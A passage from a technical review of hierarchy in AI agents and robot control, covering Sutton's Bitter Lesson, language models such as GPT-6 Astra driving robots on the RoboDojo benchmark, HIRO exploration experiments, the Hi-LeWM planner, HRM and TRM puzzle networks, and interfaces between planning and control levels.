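Richard Sutton, who helped invent options, also wrote the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI systems. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of research. Researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, and the program improves. Later the gains level off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it.

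Sutton concludes from the history of four fields that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, and that researchers should build in only the ability to discover structure. Chess programs that relied on human strategy lost to programs that searched deeply on fast hardware, one of which beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on recordings beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

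A designed hierarchy could be the next item on that list. The split between a planner and a controller comes partly from people's impressions of how they think. A badly chosen hierarchy can also hurt performance, as when adding a fourth level cut H-JEPA's success on Push-T to 1%.

The alternative is to let one large sequence model learn whatever levels it needs. At each turn $t$, such a model produces some text $n_t$ and an action $a_t$, based on everything that came before:

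$$(n_t, a_t) \sim p\big(\,\cdot \mid g,\; o_1, n_1, a_1,\; \dots,\; o_{t-1}, n_{t-1}, a_{t-1},\; o_t\big)$$

Here $g$ is the instruction and $o_t$ is the camera input. Suppose the model writes "fill the kettle before fetching the cup" at the first turn. That sentence remains an input to every later action, so it works like a subgoal, although nobody designed a planning level or decided how far ahead to plan. The same network can write a ten-line plan for making tea and a one-line correction when the lid slips.

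Sutton's essay doesn't settle whether an agent should have levels. He objects to people choosing the structure, and the agent in his OaK proposal would build options for itself. A model that makes its own levels would fit his argument as well as a model with none. The essay also describes a trend over decades, so an engineer can't use it to determine what works this year. Learning needs data as well as computing power, and recordings of robot movements are still scarce.

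### What the model does and what ordinary software does

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind H-JEPA, reports the strictest test of a language model as a robot's only learned component. No learned policy sits between the language model and the robot, and the researchers did no robot-specific training for the test. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a simulated two-armed robot has a camera on each wrist and one on its head.

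1. The model receives the instruction, a short description of the task and its scoring, three camera images, and the position, tilt and opening of each gripper.
2. It reasons about the scene and calls a function that moves the grippers, giving a target for one or both. To reach for a cup, it might ask for the left gripper to be open and 10 cm above the rim. It adds a note on what it saw and why it is moving.
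3. Ordinary software checks the target. If the arm can't reach it, the model gets an error message and tries again.
4. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model gets new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended from its target, such as 20 mm.
5. The model corrects the error or goes on to the next movement, for up to 100 calls.

The model has no ready-made function for picking up or placing. It receives images from only the last two turns but keeps all earlier text, so its notes are its memory of the task.

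This loop can correct some faults. GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, had already solved eight pick-up scenes. When the researchers turned the camera images upside down, it still succeeded in all eight. When they shifted every movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it succeeded in three. In another test they reversed the robot's axes, and in one successful run Astra generated a note that its estimate of forward and back was the wrong way round.

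A target for the gripper is not yet a command for the motors. Software has to find joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics. It takes geometry and no learning. Consider a simple arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two segments, each 30 cm long. To reach a point 40 cm ahead of the shoulder and 20 cm above it, the elbow angle $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - \ell_1^2 - \ell_2^2}{2\,\ell_1 \ell_2} = \frac{1600 + 400 - 900 - 900}{1800} \approx 0.11$$

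so the elbow bends by about 84° from straight. It can bend upwards or downwards, and either puts the gripper in the right place. The software picks one, which may matter if there is a cereal box beside the elbow. In RoboDojo, the software also plans the path but doesn't guarantee that it avoids collisions.

| Job | How often | What does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next step and where the gripper should go | Once per movement | The language model |
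| Find joint angles and a path | Once per movement | Inverse kinematics and path-planning software |
| Send positions along the path | 25 times a second in RoboDojo | An ordinary program |
| Hold each joint at its position | Typically hundreds of times a second or more | Motor controllers |
| Keep a humanoid balanced | Many times a second | A separate whole-body controller, usually a trained one |

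The general model most clearly needs help with balance. The humanoid tests in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) relied on pretrained whole-body controllers. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), when Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow.

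These systems therefore have two levels, a general model and the conventional control software beneath it, with no learned control level. The general model chooses both the steps of a task and where the hand goes, whereas Google DeepMind's design splits those choices between the reasoning model and the VLA. The conventional software has no cameras, so in the RoboDojo set-up nothing reacts to the scene between one call to the model and the next. That is harmless while an arm crosses an empty worktop, but a robot pouring boiling water would pour for a few seconds without responding to what happens.

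### Programs that the model writes for itself

A language model can shorten the time it acts without looking by writing the fast control program itself. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote a program that sends targets to a real robot's arms 30 times a second and stops the arms if something goes wrong. The researchers then froze the program, and Astra used it to make movements lasting one to three seconds, looking again after each.

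Zhang, Wang and colleagues went further with a simulated piano. Astra wrote a controller that sends 45 joint commands to a pair of robot hands 20 times a second, and improved the code over repeated practice runs. The program chose every movement during the performance. In November 2026, a team tested programs developed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a real two-armed robot, with the model absent. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a 92% success rate across eight tasks, with 30 trials each.

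Such a program is a control level that a model built, so these cases support Sutton's view that machines should find the structure, although the models did not start from nothing. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, describes work by Ken Goldberg's group in which coding agents assemble a robot program from modules for perception, grasping and motion planning. The agents test the program in simulation, find the module that failed, and change it. People supplied the reusable skills, much as they do in task and motion planning, and the agents did the engineer's job of combining them.

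The agents can also build the simulator. A general model used a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar to make a simulation, in which other agents improved the program. In one trial on the real robot, the robot knocked the bar over because the video hadn't shown how heavy the bar was. Lorica also reports a trial by the warehouse robotics company Ambi Robotics, in which agents studied 500 events from production and proposed three fixes in about ten hours. Two slowed the robots down, and the third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour.

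### Astra on RoboDojo

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. It completed 22.5% of the 2,100 attempts and ranked above all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same conventional software underneath, and DeepSeek-Flash, which had fewer attempts, completed 1.9%. That software alone therefore can't explain Astra's result.

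The benchmark averages five categories of task. The table compares Astra's success rates with those of two of the strongest specialised policies.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Long horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
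| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra's first place depends on the open-ended category. Without that category, Astra would average 20.4% and DM0.5 23.7%. Astra also received a written description of each task, while the specialised policies did not. This may have helped it most on tasks where the instruction was hard to understand.

The long-horizon row fits worst with the idea that one general model will handle both kinds of decision. Astra succeeded about a quarter as often as G0.5, although a language model should be good at planning many steps. In the tower-building task, it succeeded in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best specialised policy, and in one recorded failure it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The plan was fine, but a long task gives an arm with poor control more chances to fail. Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, against 42%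 for the best policy. However, it succeeded in 40% of attempts at solving an equation with objects on the table, a task none of the public policies could do.

Demonstrations didn't make up for Astra's lack of skill. The researchers gave Astra a demonstration of the same task with the objects in other places and compared 340 matched attempts. Success was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with a text description. The drop with images and gripper positions could be chance, but the drop with text is probably real. The researchers suggest that Astra may copy positions from the demonstration that are wrong for the new scene, or that a demonstration adds little when the problem is precision. In the pilot study in VICTR, demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped the VLA π0.5.

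The team also tried Astra on real arms and stopped early, because the model repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a safety study of Claude models controlling a simulated robot, cites this work for the claim that Astra beat state-of-the-art VLAs at manipulation. It also cites *Astranomy* (2026), a study of Astra as a robot policy by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of NVIDIA. Astra's average results on RoboDojo support the claim, but it lost to the best specialised policies on precision, memory and long tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra on five benchmarks, including RoboDojo, and found much the same profile. Astra was strong on understanding and memory, but unreliable on long tasks, precision and coordinating two arms.

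### Scaling or robot training

The September figures were out of date by November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the model reached 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The article doesn't specify whether these are success rates or RoboDojo's more generous score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks. Astra had a success rate of 22.5% and a score of 29.0, so Fable 5.2 more than doubled Astra's result on either measure.

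Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one rating, which gives the odds that one system will outscore another. Playground, which sells model evaluations, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

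This looks like an example of the bitter lesson, in which general models overtake specialized ones as they grow. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's Project Fetch. In August 2025, the company asked two teams of employees, none of them roboticists, to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best released model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

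In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

| | Time for the four tasks both teams had finished |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. But the tasks mostly consisted of writing software, for example to connect to the camera and laser sensor, track the robot's path and detect the ball, and none required low-level control. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't nudge it home, which needs quick corrections after every push. People with a handheld controller managed this after some practice.

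Playground's data suggest that general scaling doesn't explain the jump in late 2026. Language models control robots largely by writing code, and across 21 of them the robot rating closely followed coding ability. The newest leaders didn't fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, which means about nine times the odds of winning. Playground believes that labs have begun training models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this.

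If Playground is right, the leading general models are becoming more like VLAs, with far more knowledge and a different way of issuing commands. That would weaken the claim that a model gets good at moving things without learning from movement. It wouldn't refute Sutton's weaker claim, since he objects to built-in structure, not to more data.

### The reply from companies that build robot policies

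According to 第一财经's *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026), companies that train robot models have tested Astra on their own machines and broadly agree that it is good at understanding and at planning long tasks, but is slow, uses many tokens and still can't do fine manipulation. Wang Hao, chief technology officer of the Chinese company X Square Robot, expects a long effort and doesn't think a general model will solve the industry's problems all at once.

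Their most concrete complaint is about time. At 18.56 seconds per decision, 100 decisions would take about 31 minutes. A loading step on a BMW production line takes 37 seconds, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Astra needs slightly longer than that to make two decisions. The same article describes a run that took four hours and cost $55 to put pens in a holder. Costs vary with the task and set-up, and Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reports about $5 per attempt.

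Problems with contact are harder to fix with faster computers. In RoboDojo the model receives images, positions and joint angles but no force measurements. A position-controlled arm behaves roughly like a spring, so the force it applies is its stiffness times the distance between its target and the point where something stops it. Suppose the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the model, estimating depth from ordinary images, puts the target 2 cm below the surface of the table. The gripper then presses with 40 newtons, about the weight of a 4 kg bag, and the model gets no sign of this until the movement is over. The results fit this account. In one test on a cheap arm, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2, according to 机器之心.

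The companies also question reliability, because many impressive demonstrations are single successes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows Astra folding a T-shirt, stacking towel rolls into a pyramid and sorting batteries on real arms, and reports one success in one attempt, or two in two, for nearly every task. With only one attempt, a robot that works half the time has a 50% chance of a perfect score.

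Several companies have responded by putting Astra on top of their own models. According to 第一财经, they build software that decides which skill to call and whether to continue, with a learned policy below it and a real-time controller below that. The results so far favour such combinations. In the six-domain study that relied on whole-body controllers for humanoids, hybrids that added a learned policy did better overall than Astra's own commands in several manipulation tests. In another experiment, reported by 数智前线, Astra only checked the movements a VLA proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining the VLA.

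Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, disagrees. He has predicted that GPT-7 could solve the whole problem, according to 数智前线. Unitree is best known for robot bodies, so it would have less to lose if that happened than a company that sells a robot model.

Most of the reply relies on tests of the September version of Astra. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold over the next three months. On the hardest tasks of a real-robot benchmark, however, the top language model still finishes only one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens, while a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. An hour of robot work therefore costs about $230 in tokens alone.

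## What hierarchy adds, and when it adds nothing

Hierarchy could help an agent explore, shrink its search for a plan, reduce compounding error, or give it a better measure of progress towards the goal. A hierarchical agent usually differs from a flat one in several of these ways, so a higher score doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, researchers have to change one part at a time, and several who did so found that a flat agent could do about as well.

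### Exploration

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or push the block through a maze. Flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps, while HIRO, in which a manager sets subgoals for a worker, did well. The team defined these subgoals as changes in the robot's position on the floor, so that a badly learned goal space couldn't distort the comparison.

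A manager's decisions last for many steps and refer to something meaningful, such as a place to walk to rather than a torque at a joint. Either property might help the agent find reward or learn from reward it has already found.

HIRO's manager normally holds each subgoal for 10 steps and learns from 10-step stretches of experience. When these two numbers were varied separately, learning from stretches of more than one step was crucial in two tasks, but longer stretches brought no clear further gain. Holding subgoals for longer during exploration helped in three tasks, though an agent that changed its subgoal at every step still often made more progress than the flat agents.

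Next, the team trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, using 70% data from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided it used multi-step rewards. In ordinary Q-learning, each correction carries information about a distant reward back one step, but a learner that adds up the next three rewards carries it back three steps at a time. Flat agents that used multi-step rewards but had only their own experience still failed, so the shadow agent succeeded mainly because of HIRO's data.

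Finally, the team gave flat agents better ways to explore. One method trained two flat policies, one to earn reward and one to reach randomly chosen goals, and switched between them at random every few steps. The other trained five flat policies to earn reward and switched among them. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Switching at every step almost always worked worse than keeping one policy for a while.

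A random walk illustrates the reason. If the tea robot moves its gripper 1 mm in a random direction 50 times a second, after a minute the gripper will typically be about 5.5 cm from where it started. If the robot keeps each direction for a whole second, the gripper will typically end up about 39 cm away, although its path is just as long. It might then reach the tap, which it would almost never do if it changed direction every millimetre.

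Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration and that flat agents can have it too. They add that Jong, Hester and Stone found much the same for hand-designed options in 2008. Keeping the policies separate still helped, since merging them into one network hurt both HIRO and the flat methods that switched between policies. The method with random goals used a goal space chosen by people, so it didn't show that an agent could find good goals by itself.

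Other experiments suggest that hierarchy helps with more than exploration. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), hierarchical agents generally beat flat ones even though a flat policy generated all the training data, but the gain seemed to shrink as levels were added. The agents stored their policies in tables, which is practical only for small problems.

Agents that learn from fixed recordings don't explore. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares HIQL, which has two levels, with GCIQL, a flat method. On Push-T, with the goal 75 steps away, HIQL succeeded in 20% of trials and GCIQL in 7.5%. In unfamiliar mazes with goals at a medium distance, the scores were 73% and 40%. The two methods also learn their value functions differently, so hierarchy may not explain the whole gap.

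### A planning level that made planning worse

When a planner uses a model trained on recordings, a second level is worth adding only if it shortens searches and improves predictions. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called Hi-LeWM. It freezes LeWM, the flat model from the H-JEPA experiments, and adds a high-level model that predicts the effect of macro-actions. As in HWM, a search over macro-actions produces a subgoal, and the unchanged flat planner searches for movements that reach it.

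The table gives success on Push-T, averaged over three random seeds with 50 trials each.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hierarchy, unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchy, search kept near training data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

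With an unrestricted search, the hierarchy performed worse than the flat planner at every distance. To find the cause, the team replaced the predicted subgoals with real future states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the frozen low-level planner could work when it had good subgoals.

The problem was how the search chose macro-actions. It scored each pair only by how close the predicted final state came to the goal, ignoring the first predicted state, which is the one the low-level planner receives. The team measured how far each prediction was from the recorded state.

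| Macro-actions fed to the high-level model | Error in the first predicted state | Error in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ones | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Ones chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The model predicted that the macro-actions from the search would end with about a twentieth of the error of the recorded ones, even though the recorded ones came from movements that had actually reached the goal. This suggests that the search, which could try any list of 32 numbers, was exploiting mistakes in the model, as an unrestricted search does in HWM. The first predicted state, which served as the subgoal, was far from anything useful. When the team turned such subgoals back into images, the images were blurred and didn't match any position the robot could reach.

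The recorded macro-actions also show that jumping ahead doesn't eliminate compounding error. The high-level model's error on its second prediction was 0.104 when it started from the true intermediate state and about twice that when it started from its own first prediction.

The remedy was to keep the search close to movements that had really occurred. The team encoded many sequences of macro-actions from the training data and stored them in a bank. Each candidate in the search is then

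$$\xi = \xi_{\text{bank}} + \lambda\,\epsilon$$

where $\xi_{\text{bank}}$ is a randomly drawn stored sequence, $\epsilon$ is a small change, and $\lambda$ sets how large the change can be. The search improves only $\epsilon$. This raised success from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps and more than doubled it at 75.

At 50 steps, the hierarchy beat the flat planner only when it fixed its subgoals at the start instead of choosing new ones as it went. Caselli and colleagues suspect that frequent replanning interrupts a good sequence. At 75 steps, fixed subgoals did worse than replanning, probably because the planner couldn't correct an early mistake. A planner that chooses between these modes needs an estimate of how reliable its own predictions are.

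The reported gains over the flat planner, 11.3 points at 50 steps and 14.7 at 75, are probably somewhat too high. The team reported the best of eight settings for each hierarchical planner but only the best of three for the flat one. At 75 steps, the flat planner scored 9,000 candidates per plan, while the hierarchy scored 108,000 across its two levels, although each of its candidates involved fewer predictions. But extra search can't explain the effect of the bank, because the unrestricted hierarchy had the same search budget.

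Restricting the search matters less when the plan has no intermediate state that could be wrong. On a second task, moving a cube with a robot arm, the hierarchy with the bank succeeded in 69.3% of trials at the longest distance, compared with 66.7% for the unrestricted hierarchy and 53.3% for the flat planner. Both hierarchies did best there with a single macro-action per plan, so the predicted state that the search scored was also the subgoal.

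### Why HWM gained more

On the same Push-T task, HWM raised success at 75 steps from 17% to 61%. The flat planners in the two studies performed about equally well, so the difference probably comes from the upper level.

HWM also limits its search, but more loosely. It keeps each number in a macro-action within the range seen in training, whereas Hi-LeWM's bank keeps whole sequences close to recorded ones. HWM gained more than it should have if the restriction were all that mattered. Its upper model has 75 million parameters, against 12.5 million for all the parts that Hi-LeWM adds, and works on features from a large pretrained image encoder. HWM also plans up to five macro-actions ahead at that distance, while Hi-LeWM did best with two. Caselli and colleagues point to the larger model as an explanation. A more accurate upper model leaves fewer mistakes for the search to exploit, which would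 explain why a loose limit was enough.

Nobody has separated these factors, and planner settings could account for some of the difference, since ID-WM reports only 14% for HWM at the same distance. Testing HWM with Hi-LeWM's bank, and Hi-LeWM with an upper model the size of HWM's, would show whether accuracy or restriction contributes more.

### Fast and slow modules for puzzles

Hierarchy can also exist inside a network that never acts in the world. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network from the Singapore company Sapient with 27 million parameters. It has a fast module, meant for detailed computation, and a slow module, meant for abstract planning. The fast one updates its state $z_L$ at every step, and the slow one updates its state $z_H$ only at every $T$-th step:

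$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H,\, x) \qquad\qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, and the network produces its answer from $z_H$. An outer loop repeats the whole process up to 16 times, starting each round from the previous round's final states. During training, each round gets its own correction.

HRM learned from about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle, without pretraining. Its designers presented the results as a challenge to the usual non-hierarchical models. The table compares HRM with an ordinary network of the same size that answers in one pass, and with the smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). ARC-AGI is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples.

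| Model | Parameters | Hard sudokus | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The ARC-AGI scores come from public puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2 when the benchmark's organisers ran it on hidden puzzles. The organisers then removed parts of the system to see what produced the score.

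- **The two modules.** An ordinary transformer of the same size, placed in the same training procedure, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.
- **The outer loop.** Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.
- **The training puzzles.** HRM trains on the worked examples of the very puzzles it will face. When ARC Prize dropped all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.

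HRM also can't attempt a puzzle without a learned entry for it. These entries take up about 449 million parameters, according to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), and the usual parameter count of 27 million leaves them out.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module, enlarged the fast one and got similar results. TRM uses a single small network for both jobs, and on sudokus this beat two separate networks by 87.4% to 82.4%, but it still keeps two states. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them into one, the score fell to 71.9%, and splitting them into seven gave 77.6%. She argues that one state holds the current answer and the other the working notes, an explanation that doesn't require a hierarchy. In HRM, the state that holds the solution varies by task. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) locates it in the slow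 state for sudokus and in the fast state for mazes.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, worked out how to use a single state after all. Each number $s_d$ in their state is a running average of the network's outputs, with its own speed $a_d$:

$$s_d \leftarrow (1 - a_d)\,s_d + a_d\,o_d$$

where $o_d$ is the latest output. The fastest numbers have $a_d = 1$ and simply copy it. The slowest have $a_d = 1/49$, so after 30 updates about 54% of their old content remains. The model reads its answer only from the slower half.

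This version scored 91.2% on the sudokus, and the best version of TRM that Glass and colleagues trained scored 88.3%. Without the averaging, the score fell to 55.0%, although the model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles. With one shared speed for all the numbers, the score was 81.9%. Having several timescales added about 9 points, but they didn't have to belong to separate modules. The gain seems to come from making a small training set harder to memorise, which has little to do with planning.

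The evidence is mixed. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate modules with shared ones of the same total size. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate ones did slightly better on sudokus and on predicting the Game of Life. In language modelling, *HRM-Text* (2026) reports better results for HRM than for other networks that reuse their layers. These results show that an architecture inspired by the brain's hierarchy can succeed for reasons other than the hierarchy. They are about how a network organises its computation, so they don't establish whether a robot needs a planning level.

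### Which benefits survive

Hierarchy improves exploration, but only for an agent that gathers its own experience and rarely receives a reward. This can't help HWM, H-JEPA or a VLA trained on recordings. A flat agent can also get much of the same benefit by sticking with each behaviour for a while.

The best-supported benefit of hierarchy for planners is a shorter search. On the real robot arm in HWM, giving the flat planner one good subgoal raised its success rate from 0% to 80%, and using real future states as subgoals had a similar effect in Hi-LeWM. Hierarchy helps only when the goal is distant or the task is non-greedy, the control level can reach the subgoals, and the search stays where the upper model is reliable. On Push-T at 25 steps, where the flat planner already succeeded 94% of the time, the extra level added sources of failure without any benefit.

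In H-JEPA's simulated mazes, a better measure of progress alone improved flat planning far less than the full hierarchy did.

It is still unclear whether compounding error matters as much as the size of the search. Push-T allows a clean test because its simulator can serve as a model with no prediction error. Researchers could run the flat and hierarchical planners with the simulator in place of the learned models, giving both the same amount of compute. If the flat planner still failed at 75 steps, search would be the main obstacle. If it succeeded, better world models might remove much of the need for a second level.

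Nachum and colleagues did not test the oldest argument for hierarchy, which is that skills can be reused. Agents with learned options recovered faster than flat ones when the goal moved in a four-room grid, but kitchen tasks are harder. A fair test would train a flat agent and a hierarchical one on the same recordings of ten kitchen tasks, then count how many new attempts each needs to learn an eleventh. The flat agent should have multi-step rewards and the improved exploration, because otherwise the hierarchical agent could learn the new task faster for reasons unrelated to reuse.

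## What the planning level should pass to the control level

Researchers who agree that a robot needs two levels still disagree about the interface between them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, writes a two-level policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid \text{everything observed so far}) = \pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid \ell_t,\, I_0, \dots, I_t) \times \pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid z_t,\, q_t,\, I_t)$$

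The planning level $\pi_{\text{high}}$ takes the instruction $\ell_t$ and every camera image so far, and passes $z_t$ to the control level. The control level uses $z_t$, the current image $I_t$ and the joint positions $q_t$ to output a chunk of motor commands $A_t$. In this design the control level doesn't receive the instruction or the earlier images, so if the user asked for the blue cup a minute ago, that fact can reach the arm only through $z_t$.

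### One request in six forms

Suppose the next step in making tea is to put the cup under the spout. A planner could pass this step to the control level in at least six forms.

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| Symbol | `Place(cup, UnderSpout)` |
| Sentence | "Put the cup under the spout" |
| Goal image | A generated camera view in which the cup stands under the spout |
| Drawn path | A line on the camera image from the cup to the spot below the spout, with marks where the gripper closes and opens |
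| Latent vector | A list of numbers with no fixed meaning |
| Code | `grasp(find("cup")); move_to(below(find("spout"))); release()` |

The planning level passes symbols in H-WM, sentences in Hi Robot and π0.5, and vectors in Helix and GR00T N1. These forms differ in what information they omit, whether anything can check them before the arm moves, whether a person can read them, and what data can train the planner.

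| Form | Detail lost | Check that it is possible | Readable | Training data for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Grasp, tilt, route | Listed preconditions, then a motion planner | Yes | Hand-written rules or labelled plans |
| Sentence | Exact place, which of two similar cups | A value function, or the planner's own judgment | Yes | Web text and images, labelled robot recordings |
| Goal image | Route, force, anything hidden from the camera | Difficult, since a model can draw impossible scenes | Mostly | Video without motor commands |
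| Drawn path | Depth, rotation, force | Partly, by looking for obstacles along the line | Yes | Video, simulation, recordings of other robots |
| Latent vector | Unknown, because training decides | Only a learned check | No | Mostly robot recordings with commands |
| Code | Touch, and whatever the detectors miss | Software can reject an unreachable target | By programmers | Code from the web |

Symbols and code also involve a trade-off between vocabulary size and how well models understand the terms. *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation* (2025) found that an interface of high-level commands needed a large vocabulary to cover 33 tasks. Interfaces built from low-level terms, such as distances and angles between points, needed fewer words, but vision-language models understood them poorly.

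A more expressive interface also makes it easier for the planning level to set an impossible goal. The sentence about the cup is the same whether the gap under the spout is 15 cm or 5 cm. A latent subgoal can be worse. In Hi-LeWM, for example, the search chose states that the robot could not reach.

### Paths, phrases and points

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters to output the gripper's path as a list of image positions, each marked with whether the gripper is open. A program draws the path onto the camera image, with a colour gradient to show the order and circles where the gripper opens or closes. A small policy with a depth camera then follows the path, so the large model usually runs only once per attempt.

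The planner learned from about 770,000 questions about where objects are in an image, 320,000 simulated arm paths and 110,000 paths from recordings of other robots, none of which came from the test setting. The small policy learned from 320 demonstrations on the test robot. On 74 real tasks, the system beat OpenVLA, a flat VLA fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, by an average of 20 percentage points.

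That comparison mixes the effect of the path with other advantages, since OpenVLA had no depth camera. In a simulated test that isolates the path better, the same 3D policy scored 35% without the path and 46% with it, averaged over changes in lighting, colour, texture and camera position. Li and colleagues also gave OpenVLA the simulated data that had helped train their planner. In a small pick-and-place test, it scored 0.54 with that data and 0.58 without it. The path therefore seems to let a robot benefit from easily collected data that a flat VLA can't use well.

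How the policy receives the path also matters. After the team moved the camera, the robot finished 4 of 10 trials when the path was drawn over part of the camera image, and 9 of 10 when the policy received the path as a separate image.

A flat drawing has no depth. A point $u$ pixels to the right of the image centre lies at a sideways distance

$$x = \frac{d\,u}{f}$$

where $d$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 600, $u$ is 120, and the planner means a point in the air 50 cm away, so $x$ is 10 cm. If the control level takes the depth of the worktop behind it, 80 cm away, it places the point 16 cm to the side and 30 cm too far back. *3D HAMSTER* (2026) identifies this distortion in systems that feed flat paths to 3D policies. Its planner outputs 3D points instead, and it did better than 2D guidance in simulation and on real robots.

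Another remedy for lost detail is to use sentences that describe smaller movements. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that first predicts a phrase such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", then predicts the motor command from the phrase, the task and the image. Picking up a can and pouring from a cup have different names but begin with the same movements, so recordings of one can help the model learn the other. After finding that human labellers sometimes misjudged the direction of a movement, the team used a program to produce more than 2,500 phrases from the arm's recorded motion.

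RT-H did 15% better than RT-2 across a wide range of tasks. When a person corrected it in words during a movement, success rose to nearly 100%. Belkhale and colleagues say that finer phrases help the control level more but are harder for the planning level to predict. Predicting a phrase and then an action doubles the computing time of a model with 55 billion parameters. Because RT-H predicts a new phrase for every action, it is a test of finer wording, not of longer planning.

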